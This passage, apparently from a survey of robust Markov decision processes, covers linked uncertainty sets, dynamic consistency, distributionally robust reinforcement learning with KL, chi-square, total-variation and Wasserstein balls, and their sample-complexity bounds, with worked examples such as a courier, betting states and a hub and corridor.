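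The places become states in which the agent has no choices, and the process earns a reward of 1 whenever it is at its starting place. Nature picks the transition probabilities along the roads, but the probabilities leading into each place must also add up to 1. This constraint links the states and implies that the process returns to the start within $n$ steps on average. Nature minimizes the total discounted reward. The lowest possible total is $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, which is reached only if the process returns after exactly $n$ steps every time, and that requires a round trip of the kind in question. An efficient way to compute the worst case would therefore also solve the round-trip problem efficiently.

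Linked sets can also make memory useful. An agent cannot raise its guarantee by learning from experience when the set is convex and s-rectangular, but Grand-Clément gives a convex linked set for which it can. There are two states, and the probability $p$ that the next state is the first one is the same whatever the current state and action. The agent knows only that $p$ is between 0 and 1. At each step it bets on whether the state will stay the same or change. The reward is −1 for a wrong bet, 0 for a correct bet on "same", and 1 for a correct bet on "change".

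The best stationary policy bets on "same" two thirds of the time, which loses a third of a point per step on average for every $p$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ its return is −3.33. A better policy bets this way for two steps, records which state occurred after the first step, and from then on bets as if that state were the more likely one. It guarantees a return of at least −2.66.

If nature could choose $p$ separately in each state, it would set $p$ to 2/3 in the first and 1/3 in the second. The two bets would then be equally bad in each state, and learning could not help the agent. When the states share one $p$, making the bets equally bad in one state leaves a favourable bet in the other, which the agent can find by learning.

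### Factor models

In many applications, a few common causes affect the transition probabilities throughout the problem. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, model this with $r$ factors, each of which is a distribution over next states. A set is r-rectangular if every row of the kernel has the form

$$P(s,a,\cdot) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_{sa}(i)\, w^i, \qquad w^i \in \mathcal{W}^i,$$

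where the weights $u_{sa}(i)$ are known, non-negative and sum to 1. Nature picks each factor $w^i$ from its own set $\mathcal{W}^i$, separately from the other factors, but one factor may influence many states. Any uncertainty set at all fits the formula if the factors may depend on each other, with one factor for each state-action pair, so the useful restriction is that nature chooses them separately.

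Goyal and Grand-Clement prove that value iteration solves these problems and that some stationary, deterministic policy is optimal, provided that rewards depend only on the state and action. If $v$ is the vector of next-state values, then the expected next value after action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\sum_{i} u_{sa}(i)\,\big(w^i \cdot v\big).$$

Since the weights are nonnegative, nature does the most harm by minimizing each $w^i \cdot v$. The same choice of factors is therefore worst for every state and action.

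But when rewards don't depend on the next state, an r-rectangular set has the same robust value as its sa-rectangular extension, so the link gives the agent no protection either. The courier's set is not r-rectangular, because its factors would always have to move in opposite directions rather than independently.

If rewards depend on the next state, the same distribution can be bad in one state and good in another. This happens in the betting example, which is r-rectangular with a single factor. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows that with such rewards, finding a policy's worst-case return is NP-hard even with a single factor.

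### Which sets suit dynamic programming

*Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) identifies the property that makes state-by-state minimisation valid. Nature has a separate objective in each state, which can be any linear function of that state's rows. Whatever these objectives are, the uncertainty set must contain a single kernel that minimises all of them at once. The courier's set lacks this property because the worst wind is 0.3 for one shore and 0.9 for the other. Among closed, convex sets, only the s-rectangular ones have it.

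A weaker test is enough when rewards don't depend on the next state, because the objectives in all states then use the same vector of next-state values. Sets that pass include r-rectangular sets, sets that are s-rectangular in some states and r-rectangular in the rest, and some sets in which nature chooses both the weights and the factors. But each gives every stationary policy the same worst-case return as its rectangular extension does, so Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude that these models don't provide a genuinely different assessment of a policy.

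This equivalence seems at first to conflict with the results of Goyal and Grand-Clement, who presented factor models as less conservative and reported two numerical examples in which their policy beat one computed from an s-rectangular set. Given the equivalence, the gain must have come from comparing the factor set with a rectangular set other than its own extension, not from the link between states. Factors may still be a good way to build a tighter set from data, but a rectangular planner could use that set just as well.

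### Limiting how often things go wrong

Another way to reduce pessimism is to limit how many times nature may depart from the nominal kernel. The "lightning does not strike twice" model allows at most $k$ departures along any path. If a machine works on 90% of ordinary days and 50% of bad ones, a rectangular planner, who assumes every day is bad, expects five working days out of ten. A planner who allows for at most two bad days expects 8.2.

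Dynamic programming works here if the planner adds the number of departures nature has left to the description of the state. Let $V_m(s)$ be the robust value of state $s$ with $m$ departures left, and $\bar p_{sa}$ the nominal row. For $m \ge 1$,

$$V_m(s) = \max_a \min\Big\{ \sum_{s'} \bar p_{sa}(s')\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V_m(s')\big],\; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{sa}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V_{m-1}(s')\big] \Big\},$$

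and $V_0$ is the ordinary value under the nominal kernel. Nature either leaves the row alone or spends one departure. The agent's best action can depend on $m$, so it may act differently on two visits to the same state, but the count is all it needs to remember.

However, the agent must know that count, and it normally sees only the next state. Grand-Clément points out that it is unclear how the agent could infer from the next state that the transition probabilities had departed from the nominal row. It could do so, for example, if the process reached a state to which the nominal row assigns zero probability.

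k-rectangular sets generalise this idea for problems with a fixed number of steps in which the agent visits each state at most once. Take any group of states, and suppose that some of the rows outside the group become known. This may narrow down which rows are possible inside the group. The set is k-rectangular if, for every group, at most $k$ different sets of possible rows can result. An s-rectangular set has $k=1$, because rows elsewhere reveal nothing. A limit of $K$ departures gives $k = K+1$. If the courier's $p$ could only be 0.3 or 0.9, then $k$ would be 3, since the east shore's possible rows are both, only the first or only the second. With a continuous range for $p$, no finite $k$ is enough.

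The planner adds the current set of possibilities to the state and solves the larger problem recursively. This again assumes that the agent sees more than usual, in this case the transition probabilities nature used after each move.

### A fixed kernel or a changing one

In most of the models so far, nature picks one transition kernel and keeps it. Nature could instead pick a new kernel from the same set at every step, which would suit an environment whose dynamics drift.

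If nature can change over time and picks its transition rows after seeing the current state, links between states no longer restrict it. It can use $p = 0.3$ whenever the courier is in the west and $p = 0.9$ in the east. Grand-Clément proves that any stationary policy then has the same worst case as under the s-rectangular extension, or under the sa-rectangular extension if nature also sees the action first. A planner might therefore use a rectangular set because the errors are unrelated or because the dynamics may change in response to the state.

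A nature that must choose before seeing the current state is weaker, but it can still do more harm than a fixed one. In one of Grand-Clément's two-state examples, the agent earns 1 whenever the state stays the same. One kernel always leads to the first state, another to the second, and the uncertainty set contains these two and all their mixtures. A nature that can change kernels alternates between the two so that the state changes at every step and the agent earns nothing. With the worst fixed mixture, the agent still earns about 4.99 out of a possible 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

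The two kinds of nature give the same robust value when the uncertainty set is closed, convex and s-rectangular. Grand-Clément and colleagues extend this result to any closed, convex set that is compatible with dynamic programming, provided that rewards do not depend on the next state.

Convexity matters for this result. In the earlier three-state example with $p$ fixed at either 0 or 1, the agent gained by learning from its first try. If nature can switch $p$ between 0 and 1 on each visit, the agent learns nothing about the second try from the first and can do no better than toss a coin every time.

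Learning raises the guarantee only if the agent can infer something about future transitions from past ones. This is impossible when nature can pick any row in the set on each visit, so a stationary policy is optimal. A fixed kernel makes learning possible, but learning may still not raise the guarantee, as with convex s-rectangular sets. A limit on the number of departures is an intermediate case. Nature's choices change over time, but each departure leaves fewer for later, so it helps to know how many have already occurred.

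### Plans the agent would not keep

The courier's guarantee of 0.5 depends on deciding before finding out which shore the day starts from. Suppose the courier plans to sail and then wakes up in the west. The worst wind there is $p = 0.3$, so sailing guarantees only 0.3, while the road guarantees 0.4. In the east, sailing guarantees only 0.1. A courier who plans again each morning will therefore take the road from both shores and get 0.4, despite having preferred the plan that guaranteed 0.5 the night before.

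Economists call this a failure of dynamic consistency. The courier uses the same rule and has the same information about $p$ on both occasions, but the worst value of $p$ depends on what the courier already knows about the starting shore. The night before, the courier would do better to make a binding commitment to sail. A courier who can't do that but could choose without knowing the shore would refuse to be told, and would give up as much as 0.1 to avoid finding out. An agent with a single probability distribution over $p$ never has this reason to refuse free information.

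Not all information has this effect. If the courier could learn $p$ itself, the guarantee would still be 0.5, and the return would rise to 0.65 if $p$ turned out to be 0.9.

The robust value is defined for an agent that chooses a policy once and then follows it, so a controller that does this can get the 0.5. A controller that instead solves a new worst-case problem from its current state at each step may get less.

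Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider gave conditions for avoiding such reversals in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003). Their decision maker has a set of probability distributions, updates each one by Bayes' rule when news arrives, and ranks plans by their worst expected value. Dynamic consistency requires the set to be rectangular in the sense Ou and Bi list as the "dynamic form" of the condition. This means the set must contain every distribution that combines one member's probabilities for the next piece of news with any other members' probabilities for what follows each piece of news. The decision maker can then work backwards from the last step, and a plan that was best at the start stays best as news arrives.

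The courier can be consistent by adopting the rectangular extension, but must then plan to take the road from the start and accept 0.4. Ellsberg's urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, shows another drawback. A worst-case planner initially prefers a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". Suppose the planner will first hear whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, black may have no chance, while red has at least one in three, so the planner would want to switch from black to red.

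Making the set rectangular removes the reversal by changing the original preference. The larger set includes a case in which yellow is impossible, as if the 60 non-red balls were all black, but any ball that isn't yellow is certain to be red, as if those 60 were all yellow. "Black or yellow" never wins in that case, while "red or yellow" still guarantees at least a one-third chance of winning across the whole set. The planner therefore prefers "red or yellow" from the start, even though the urn is known to contain 60 balls that are black or yellow.

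## Learning a robust policy from data

The examples so far gave the planner an uncertainty set, but in practice it has to build one from data, collected from a simulator or from past operation. Distributionally robust reinforcement learning has three steps. The learner first estimates a nominal kernel from observed frequencies. It then draws a ball around the estimate, which contains every kernel whose rows lie within a chosen distance, the radius, of the estimated rows. Finally, it runs robust value iteration on the ball.

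The radius usually doesn't depend on sample size. A robot may train in a simulator and then work in a warehouse with a more slippery floor, and the radius represents how different the warehouse might be. More simulated data gives a better estimate of the ball's centre but doesn't shrink the ball. Researchers therefore ask how many samples the learner needs to find a policy whose robust value, over the ball around the simulator's true kernel, is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

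### An older model with a similar name

In a distributionally robust MDP, as the term was first used, the kernel is itself random. The planner does not know its distribution $\mu$, only that $\mu$ belongs to some set $\mathcal{M}$. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines the planner's problem as

$$\max_\pi \min_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mu}\big[R(\pi,P)\big].$$

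*Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (Yu and Xu, 2015) lets the planner define $\mathcal{M}$ by facts such as the mean and covariance of the unknown parameters. Ou and Bi note that such sets are more common in distributionally robust MDPs than in robust MDPs.

The answer depends on how often the kernel is drawn. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls a kernel "static" if it is drawn once at the start and "resampled" if it is drawn again at every step. Suppose that in the three-state example $p$ is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. With resampling, $a_1$ succeeds 60% of the time and past tries don't help predict the next one, so the problem is equivalent to one with a fixed $p$ of 0.6. With a static kernel, the agent can learn the value of $p$ from experience and switch to the better action, which succeeds 70%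 of the time if $p$ is 0.3 and 90% if $p$ is 0.9.

If the kernel is static, the planner can benefit from learning about it, but planning is intractable in general, even when the planner knows $\mu$ and $\mu$ covers only two kernels. Planning is much easier if the kernel is resampled, because only the average kernel matters. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that if nature picks a distribution separately for each state, and the possible average kernels form a closed, convex set, then the resampled problem is an s-rectangular robust MDP over those averages. Under resampling, the distribution over kernels therefore gives the planner a new way to build an uncertainty set, but it doesn't lead to a new kind of robust behaviour. For example, a planner with kernels estimated at several similar sites could let nature shift each of them a little and then plan over the averages of the shifted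 kernels.

### Four kinds of ball

Let $\bar p$ be a nominal row, $p$ the row nature picks instead, and $\sigma$ the radius. Most work uses one of four distances.

| Ball | Condition on $p$ | Can nature add next states that $\bar p$ rules out? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12 \sum_{s'} \lvert p(s') - \bar p(s') \rvert \le \sigma$ | Yes, any state |
| Chi-square | $\sum_{s'} (p(s') - \bar p(s'))^2 / \bar p(s') \le \sigma$ | No |
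| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | $\sum_{s'} p(s') \log \big(p(s') / \bar p(s')\big) \le \sigma$ | No |
| Wasserstein | The cheapest way to turn $\bar p$ into $p$ costs at most $\sigma$, where moving probability $m$ over a distance $d$ costs $md$ | Yes, at a cost that grows with distance |

The Wasserstein condition needs a measure of distance between states, which the designer has to supply. Some versions use a power of that distance.

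Each robust backup minimises the expected next value $\sum_{s'} p(s')v(s')$ over all rows in a ball, which looks like a search over as many numbers as there are states. For each of the first three balls, duality reduces it to a search over one number. The KL case shows how. For any row in the ball, $\mathrm{KL}(p,\bar p) - \sigma$ is zero or negative, so for any $\lambda > 0$

$$\sum_{s'} p(s')v(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} p(s')v(s') + \lambda\big(\mathrm{KL}(p,\bar p) - \sigma\big).$$

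Now minimise the right-hand side over all distributions, inside the ball or not. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$p(s') \;\propto\; \bar p(s')\,e^{-v(s')/\lambda},$$

and substituting this back gives a lower bound on the worst case. Every $\lambda$ gives such a bound, and because the problem is convex, the highest of them is exact:

$$\min_{\mathrm{KL}(p,\bar p)\le\sigma} \sum_{s'} p(s')v(s') = \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ -\lambda \log \sum_{s'} \bar p(s')\,e^{-v(s')/\lambda} - \lambda\sigma \Big\}.$$

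In the earlier backup example, an action led to states worth 10, 6 and 2 with nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With a KL radius of 0.1, the best $\lambda$ is about 7.3, the worst-case probabilities are about (0.31, 0.32, 0.37), and the expectation falls from 7.2 to 5.76. A total-variation radius of 0.1 gave 6.4, though the two radii are not in the same units. The KL worst case reweights every state according to its value, while the total-variation worst case left the middle state's probability unchanged.

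For a small enough chi-square radius $\sigma$, the worst-case expectation of the next value is its nominal expectation minus $\sqrt{\sigma}$ times its standard deviation. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the general dual, which also caps the highest values. In the example, a chi-square radius of 0.1 gives 6.21.

### Outcomes the model rules out

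The KL formula multiplies each state's nominal probability by some factor to get nature's probability, so a state with nominal probability zero keeps probability zero. The chi-square ball has the same property because its formula divides by $\bar p(s')$.

This affects how the agent behaves. Suppose that under the nominal kernel a second action always leads to a state worth 7. A planner with a KL ball values this action at 7 whatever the radius, while the noisy action above drops to 5.76. With a total-variation ball, the worst-case kernel can send the agent to the lowest-valued state anywhere in the problem. If that state is worth 2, a radius of 0.1 lowers the certain action to 6.5 and the noisy one to 6.4. Both planners prefer the certain action, by 1.24 with the KL ball and by 0.1 with the total-variation ball.

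Planning with a KL ball favours actions whose outcomes the estimated model treats as certain. That is reasonable if the certainty comes from knowledge, such as the fact that a locked door stays shut, but riskier if it comes from a small sample. An outcome with a 5% chance fails to appear in 20 trials about 36% of the time. The estimated row then gives it probability zero, and a KL ball of any radius excludes it. A total-variation ball allows for the missing outcome, but also for physically impossible ones, such as a robot jumping to a distant location in one step. A Wasserstein ball is a compromise, since it allows for missing outcomes but limits how much probability can move to distant states. If the distance between states follows physical distance, planning with this ball penalises a path along a cliff edge much more than the same path far from the edge.

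When the radius of a KL ball is large enough, an action's worst-case value depends on which next states are possible but not on their probabilities. Let $p_{\min}$ be the smallest positive probability in the nominal kernel. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) show in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* that once the radius reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, nature can put all the probability on the worst next state that the nominal kernel allows. The noisy action reaches this point at a radius of 1.61, where its value is 2. In this case, adding another possible next state, however unlikely, can lower an action's value but never raise it.

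The choice of ball matters even more when there are safety constraints. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) studies agents that must keep some total, such as a safety score, above a threshold in the worst case. Its method allows an action only if the agent could still meet the threshold from every next state that is possible under some kernel in the ball. A total-variation ball makes every next state possible, so a single state from which the threshold can't be met rules out every action, however small the radius. With a KL or chi-square ball, the agent only has to avoid actions that could lead to such a state under the nominal kernel.

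### How much data robustness costs

Most sample bounds assume a simulator that the learner can query for any state and action. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, ordinary reinforcement learning needs, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

samples in total. For a total-variation ball of radius $\sigma$, Shi and colleagues prove that the learner needs

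$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}\,\varepsilon^2},$$

and that no method can do substantially better. This is never more than the ordinary figure. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, it is ten times less.

Shi and colleagues trace the saving to the fact that robust values differ less between states. From any state, nature can send the agent to the worst state with probability at least $\sigma$, so a good starting position helps for only about $1/\sigma$ steps. If $v_{\max}$ and $v_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest robust values, then

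$$v_{\max} \le 1 + \gamma\big[(1-\sigma)v_{\max} + \sigma v_{\min}\big], \qquad \text{so} \qquad v_{\max} - v_{\min} \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma+\gamma\sigma}.$$

With the same numbers the gap is at most 9.2, while in an ordinary problem it can approach 100.

But this also makes the comparison less favourable to robustness than it looks. An error of 1 is about 1% of the largest possible gap in the ordinary problem and about 11% in the robust one. For the same accuracy relative to that gap, the formulas imply that the robust problem needs roughly ten times more data. Robust learning with a total-variation ball needs less data for a fixed error partly because there is less to gain from choosing a good policy.

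With a chi-square ball, learning a robust policy can take more samples than learning an ordinary one, even at the same $\varepsilon$. Shi and colleagues show that when the radius $\sigma$ is around 1, the learner needs about $SA/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ samples, which is 100 times the ordinary figure at $\gamma = 0.99$. For very large radii, the number keeps growing in proportion to $\sigma$. The difficulty comes from rare events. A chi-square radius of 1 allows a probability of 0.0001 to rise to about 0.01, so a small error in estimating the original probability becomes a much larger error in the raised one. A total-variation ball allows the same increase whatever the original probability, so it doesn't magnify the error.

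For KL balls, the best earlier upper bound was

$$\frac{SA}{p_{\min}(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}.$$

This had to be too high for small radii, because a ball of radius zero is just the ordinary problem. Wang and colleagues replace it, for radii up to 1, with

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\left(\min\Big\{e^{2\sigma/p_{\min}},\; 1+\frac{2\sqrt{\sigma}}{p_{\min}},\; \frac{2}{p_{\min}}\Big\} + \frac{\sqrt{\sigma}}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

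If the radius is below both $p_{\min}$ and $(1-\gamma)^2$, this matches the ordinary figure, so robustness requires no extra data. But at $\gamma = 0.99$ the radius must then be below 0.0001, which lets nature move less than 1% of the probability in any row.

At larger radii, learning a robust policy takes many more samples than learning an ordinary one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $p_{\min} = 0.001$ and a radius of 0.5, the earlier upper bound was 100,000 times the ordinary sample requirement, and the new one is about 1,500 times. Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound of about 80 times the ordinary requirement in this case, so a large increase is unavoidable.

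Once the radius reaches $\log(1/p_{\min})$, the data requirement falls to $SA/p_{\min}$, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$, because the learner only has to see each possible next state once rather than estimate its probability. This takes about $1/p_{\min}$ tries per action. An extremely pessimistic learner can therefore need far less data than a moderately pessimistic one.

All of these methods store an estimated kernel, which takes up to $S^2A$ numbers. Q-learning stores only one value estimate for each state-action pair. After each transition, it moves that pair's estimate a little towards the observed reward plus the discounted value of the observed next state. This update is hard to make robust because the observed next state comes from the nominal kernel, not the worst one.

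Jiao and Li (2025), in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, get around this for total-variation balls by sometimes replacing the observed next state with the lowest-valued state in the problem. The learner always replaces a state whose value is above a threshold, replaces a state at the threshold with some probability, and keeps a state below it. In the example with values 10, 6 and 2 and a radius of 0.1, the best state comes up half the time, so replacing it one time in five moves exactly 0.1 of the probability. The learner estimates the threshold and the replacement probability from the same stream of data.

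The method needs storage proportional to $SA$ and learns from one continuous run under a fixed policy. In the version revised in October 2026, its sample bound is

$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^3\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}\,\varepsilon^2} + \frac{t_{\mathrm{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)},$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ is the long-run share of time that the run spends on its rarest state-action pair and $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$ measures how long the run takes to forget where it started. The best previous bound for a single run grew with $1/\mu_{\min}^9$. If the rarest pair takes up 1% of the run, that factor is $10^{18}$, compared with 100 in the new bound. The earlier result was for chi-square balls, so some of the difference may come from the ball. With a simulator, Jiao and Li need about $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as many samples as Shi and colleagues, which is the price of not storing a kernel.

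### Simulators, fixed records and live interaction

A simulator lets the learner try every action in every state equally often, but a learner with only past records can't do this. Shi and colleagues extend their results to past records by replacing $SA$, the number of state-action pairs, with $1/\mu_{\min}$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the rarest pair's share of the data. If there are 1,000 pairs and the rarest makes up one record in 100,000, the learner needs 100 times as much data as it would with a simulator. If a pair never appears in the data, the guarantee no longer holds.

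A learner that interacts with a live environment can choose its actions but not its starting state. In *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) describe an "information deficit", in which states that matter in the worst case may hardly ever come up in training. For example, a robot that almost never falls over in training gets little practice at standing up, but the worst-case transitions in a total-variation ball can make it fall at any step. Earlier studies avoided this problem by making assumptions, such as known "fail states" with the lowest possible value, so that the learner knows in advance where the worst-case transitions lead.

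Ghosh and colleagues instead use chi-square and KL balls, which prevent nature from reaching states that cannot occur in training. Their algorithm gives a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. This makes it optimistic about what it hasn't learned about the training environment, but it remains pessimistic about how deployment might differ. For episodes of $H$ steps with a chi-square ball, it needs about $H^5(1+\sigma)SA/\varepsilon^2$ samples, which matches their lower bound.

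The KL result is much weaker. The upper bound includes a factor of $e^{2H^2}$, which is about $10^{87}$ for episodes of ten steps, and the lower bound has no such factor. The algorithm did well in experiments on a gambling problem and a small grid world, so the large factor probably comes from the proof rather than the method. But there is no useful guarantee yet for live learning with KL balls unless episodes are very short.

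### Long-run averages

When the objective is long-run average reward, a problem appears that is hard to see under discounting. Suppose there are two states and no choices to make. State $G$ gives a reward of 1 per step, state $B$ gives 0, and under the nominal kernel the process never leaves its starting state. The long-run average is 1 from $G$ and 0 from $B$.

If we add a total-variation ball of radius 0.001, nature can move the process from $G$ to $B$ with probability 0.001 at each step and keep it there. The process eventually gets stuck in $B$, so the worst-case average from $G$ falls from 1 to 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same ball only lowers the value of $G$ from 10 to 9.91. An arbitrarily small amount of ambiguity can therefore determine the worst-case long-run average if it lets nature make an irreversible change.

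A KL ball contains no kernel that adds the move from $G$ to $B$, so the averages remain 1 and 0. No single number then describes the best achievable average, so the usual Bellman equation for average reward, which contains one such number, has no solution. Researchers therefore need assumptions about which states the agent can reach under every kernel in the set.

Lu, Chen and Si (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, make a fairly mild assumption. For an sa-rectangular KL ball, they require the nominal kernel to be weakly communicating and the radius to be less than $\log(1/(1-p_{\min}))$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero transition probability in the nominal kernel. A kernel is weakly communicating if some policy can take the agent between any two states, ignoring states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. The limit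 on the radius is the smallest KL distance at which nature can delete a transition, because removing a next state with probability $p$ and scaling up the others gives a KL distance of exactly $\log(1/(1-p))$. Below the limit, nature can neither add nor remove transitions, so every kernel in the ball keeps the same connections. If $p_{\min}$ is 0.01, the radius has to stay below about 0.01.

For total-variation and Wasserstein balls, Lu and colleagues show that any positive radius is enough, even if the nominal kernel has disconnected parts. Nature can then send the agent from any state to any other, so the worst-case average is the same from every state, though the example shows that this shared value may be bad.

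The amount of data needed depends on the bias span, which is the most that the starting state can change total reward after subtracting the long-run average. Lu and colleagues' bound on the number of samples grows with the square of the span. The span can be $1/\sigma$ or less for total-variation balls, but it can grow exponentially with the number of states for KL balls. Lu and colleagues construct problems where the span is over 11,000 with five states and a smallest probability of 0.1.

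Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, get sharper results for total-variation balls from a stronger assumption. For every stationary policy and every kernel in the ball, the process must end up in one and the same group of states wherever it starts. This rules out the example with $G$ and $B$. Let $H_0$ and $H_\sigma$ be the bias spans of the nominal and robust problems. The number of samples needed is then about

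$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2}\min\{H_0,H_\sigma\} \;\text{ if } \varepsilon \gtrsim \sigma H_0, \qquad \frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2}\big(\min\{H_0,H_\sigma\} + \sigma H_\sigma^2\big) \;\text{ if } \varepsilon \lesssim \sigma H_0,$$

with matching lower bounds. Earlier bounds grew with the square of a span in both cases. If both spans are 100 and the radius is 0.01, the factor multiplying $SA/\varepsilon^2$ is at most 200, compared with at least 10,000 before.

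The threshold $\sigma H_0$ also shows when robust planning is worthwhile. Yang and colleagues prove that the best robust average is at most $\sigma H_0$ below the best nominal one. With a radius of 0.01 and a nominal span of 5, ambiguity can lower the best average by at most 0.05 per step, so a learner that only needs to be within about 0.1 of the best can plan with the nominal kernel.

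## Options the agent controls and outcomes it does not

Each ferry line is an option for the traveller in the port, meaning a future course of action the agent can choose. The ten coasts are the exposure of the boat adrift, meaning the range of next states among which nature can choose. Counting successor states mixes options with exposure, but the robust Bellman equation for an sa-rectangular set separates them. Options enter through the agent's maximum over actions, and exposure enters through nature's minimum over next-state distributions.

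### More actions and larger sets

Suppose the agent gains an extra action in one state and nothing else changes. Let $T$ be the robust Bellman operator before the change and $T'$ the operator after it, with fixed points $v$ and $v'$. A maximum over a longer list of actions cannot be smaller, so $T'$ returns at least as much as $T$ in every state, whatever guess they start from. In particular, $v = Tv \le T'v$. Applying $T'$ to both sides preserves this inequality, because probabilities are never negative, so raising a next state's value cannot lower the result. Repeating the step gives

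$$v \;\le\; T'v \;\le\; T'(T'v) \;\le\; \cdots$$

The sequence converges to $v'$ because $T'$ is a contraction. Therefore $v \le v'$ in every state, which means an extra action never lowers the robust value.

If the actions stay the same and nature's set grows, the minimum is taken over more rows and cannot increase, so the new operator $T''$ satisfies $T''v \le Tv = v$. Applying $T''$ repeatedly to $v$ gives a nonincreasing sequence that converges to the new robust value $v''$, so enlarging nature's set never raises the robust value in any state ($v'' \le v$). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* calls the repeated step the contraction lemma and also uses it to prove that the order of play doesn't matter for convex s-rectangular sets.

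An extra action helps only if its worst case is better than that of the actions the agent already had, and extra rows hurt only if nature would choose them.

Both results also hold for sets that link states. A policy that ignores the new action still guarantees what it did before, and enlarging the set of kernels never raises any policy's minimum. But the robust value assumes that the agent keeps to its policy. With a linked set, an agent that replans at every step can do worse with an extra action. The courier by the lake got 0.4 instead of 0.5 by choosing again each morning, and closing the road would have prevented that loss. This can't happen with an sa-rectangular set, because replanning gives the agent no reason to change its policy.

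If the agent knows the odds of a lottery, neither the agent nor an adversary chooses the outcome, and adding another possible outcome may raise or lower the lottery's value.

### A hub and a corridor

Suppose an agent can go to a hub or a corridor. The hub has four exits, worth 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the corridor has one exit, worth 0.7. If an exit fails or the agent tries a blocked one, it ends up in a trap worth 0. There is no discounting. Whether the hub or the corridor has the higher robust value depends on what nature can do.

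| What nature can do | Hub | Corridor | What decides the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make exits fail with probability up to 0.1 in both places | 0.90 | 0.63 | The value of the best exit |
| Make exits fail with probability up to 0.4 at the hub and 0.1 in the corridor | 0.60 | 0.63 | The difference in exposure |
| Block one exit in each place, and the agent sees which before choosing | 0.80 | 0 | Whether the agent has an exit to spare |
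| Block one exit in each place, and the agent doesn't see which | 0.51 | 0 | Whether the agent can randomise over several exits |

When the failure probability is the same everywhere, it reduces the value of both places by the same factor, so the hub is worth more at any probability below 1. The hub would be worth just as much with only the exit worth 1.0, because the agent always takes the best one. Here, having more exits helps only by making it likelier that one of them is very good. If the value of each exit were an independent random number between 0 and 1, the best of four would average 0.8 and a single exit 0.5. Having more exits raises a state's POWER, a measure from Turner and co-authors, in the same way.

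When failure is more likely at the hub, the corridor is worth 0.63 and the hub 0.60. The hub's spare exits offer no protection because nature can give all of them the highest failure probability at once. A fifth exit with the same risk would make the hub the better choice only if it were worth more than 1.05. A safer exit could do so at a lower value. For example, if the exit worth 0.8 failed with probability at most 0.1, the hub would be worth 0.72.

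A difference in exposure like this can come from the data alone. Suppose the agent has tried the exits 20 times in each place without a failure. At 95% confidence, 20 successes in a row rule out a failure probability above 14%, so the corridor guarantees 0.60. At the hub, the agent has tried each exit only five times, which rules out only failure probabilities above 45%, so the best exit guarantees 0.55. The agent prefers the corridor because it knows less about each of the hub's exits. If it had moved one trial from the exit worth 0.4 to the exit worth 1.0, the hub would guarantee slightly more than the corridor. So when a planner builds nature's sets from a fixed amount of data, extra actions can lower the robust value, because they leave less data for each action and so enlarge the sets.

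A planner with a lower robust value can get a better result in practice. A planner who allows for a failure probability of at most 0.3 at the hub values the hub at 0.70 and goes there. If the true probability is 0.4, this planner gets 0.60 on average. A planner who allows for 0.4 chooses the corridor instead. Its robust value is only 0.63, but the planner gets at least that much on average if the corridor's true failure probability is at most 0.1.

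Blocking is different because nature can block only one exit, so harming one spares the others. Suppose the agent sees the blocked exit before it chooses. In the MDP, nature then moves the agent to one of four states, one for each exit that could be missing, and the agent picks the best exit that remains. If the exits are worth $u_1, \dots, u_4$, the hub is worth

$$\min_{i} \; \max_{j \ne i} \; u_j = 0.8.$$

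Nature blocks the best exit and the agent takes the second best, so the hub's value now depends directly on the number of exits. If nature could block two exits, the hub would be worth 0.6, and with three blocked, 0.4. The corridor has no spare exit, so a single block leaves the agent in the trap.

If the agent can't see which exit nature has blocked, always choosing the same exit guarantees nothing, since nature knows the policy and blocks that exit. The agent can do better by randomising, as long as nature has to commit before the draw. Let $x_i$ be the probability of choosing exit $i$. Blocking exit $i$ costs the agent $x_i u_i$, so the agent guarantees

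$$\sum_j x_j u_j \;-\; \max_i x_i u_i.$$

The best policy uses the three most valuable exits and makes $x_i u_i$ the same for each, so that nature gains nothing by choosing one over another. This gives probabilities of 0.255, 0.319 and 0.426 for the exits worth 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and a guarantee of

$$\frac{2}{\frac{1}{1.0}+\frac{1}{0.8}+\frac{1}{0.6}} \approx 0.51.$$

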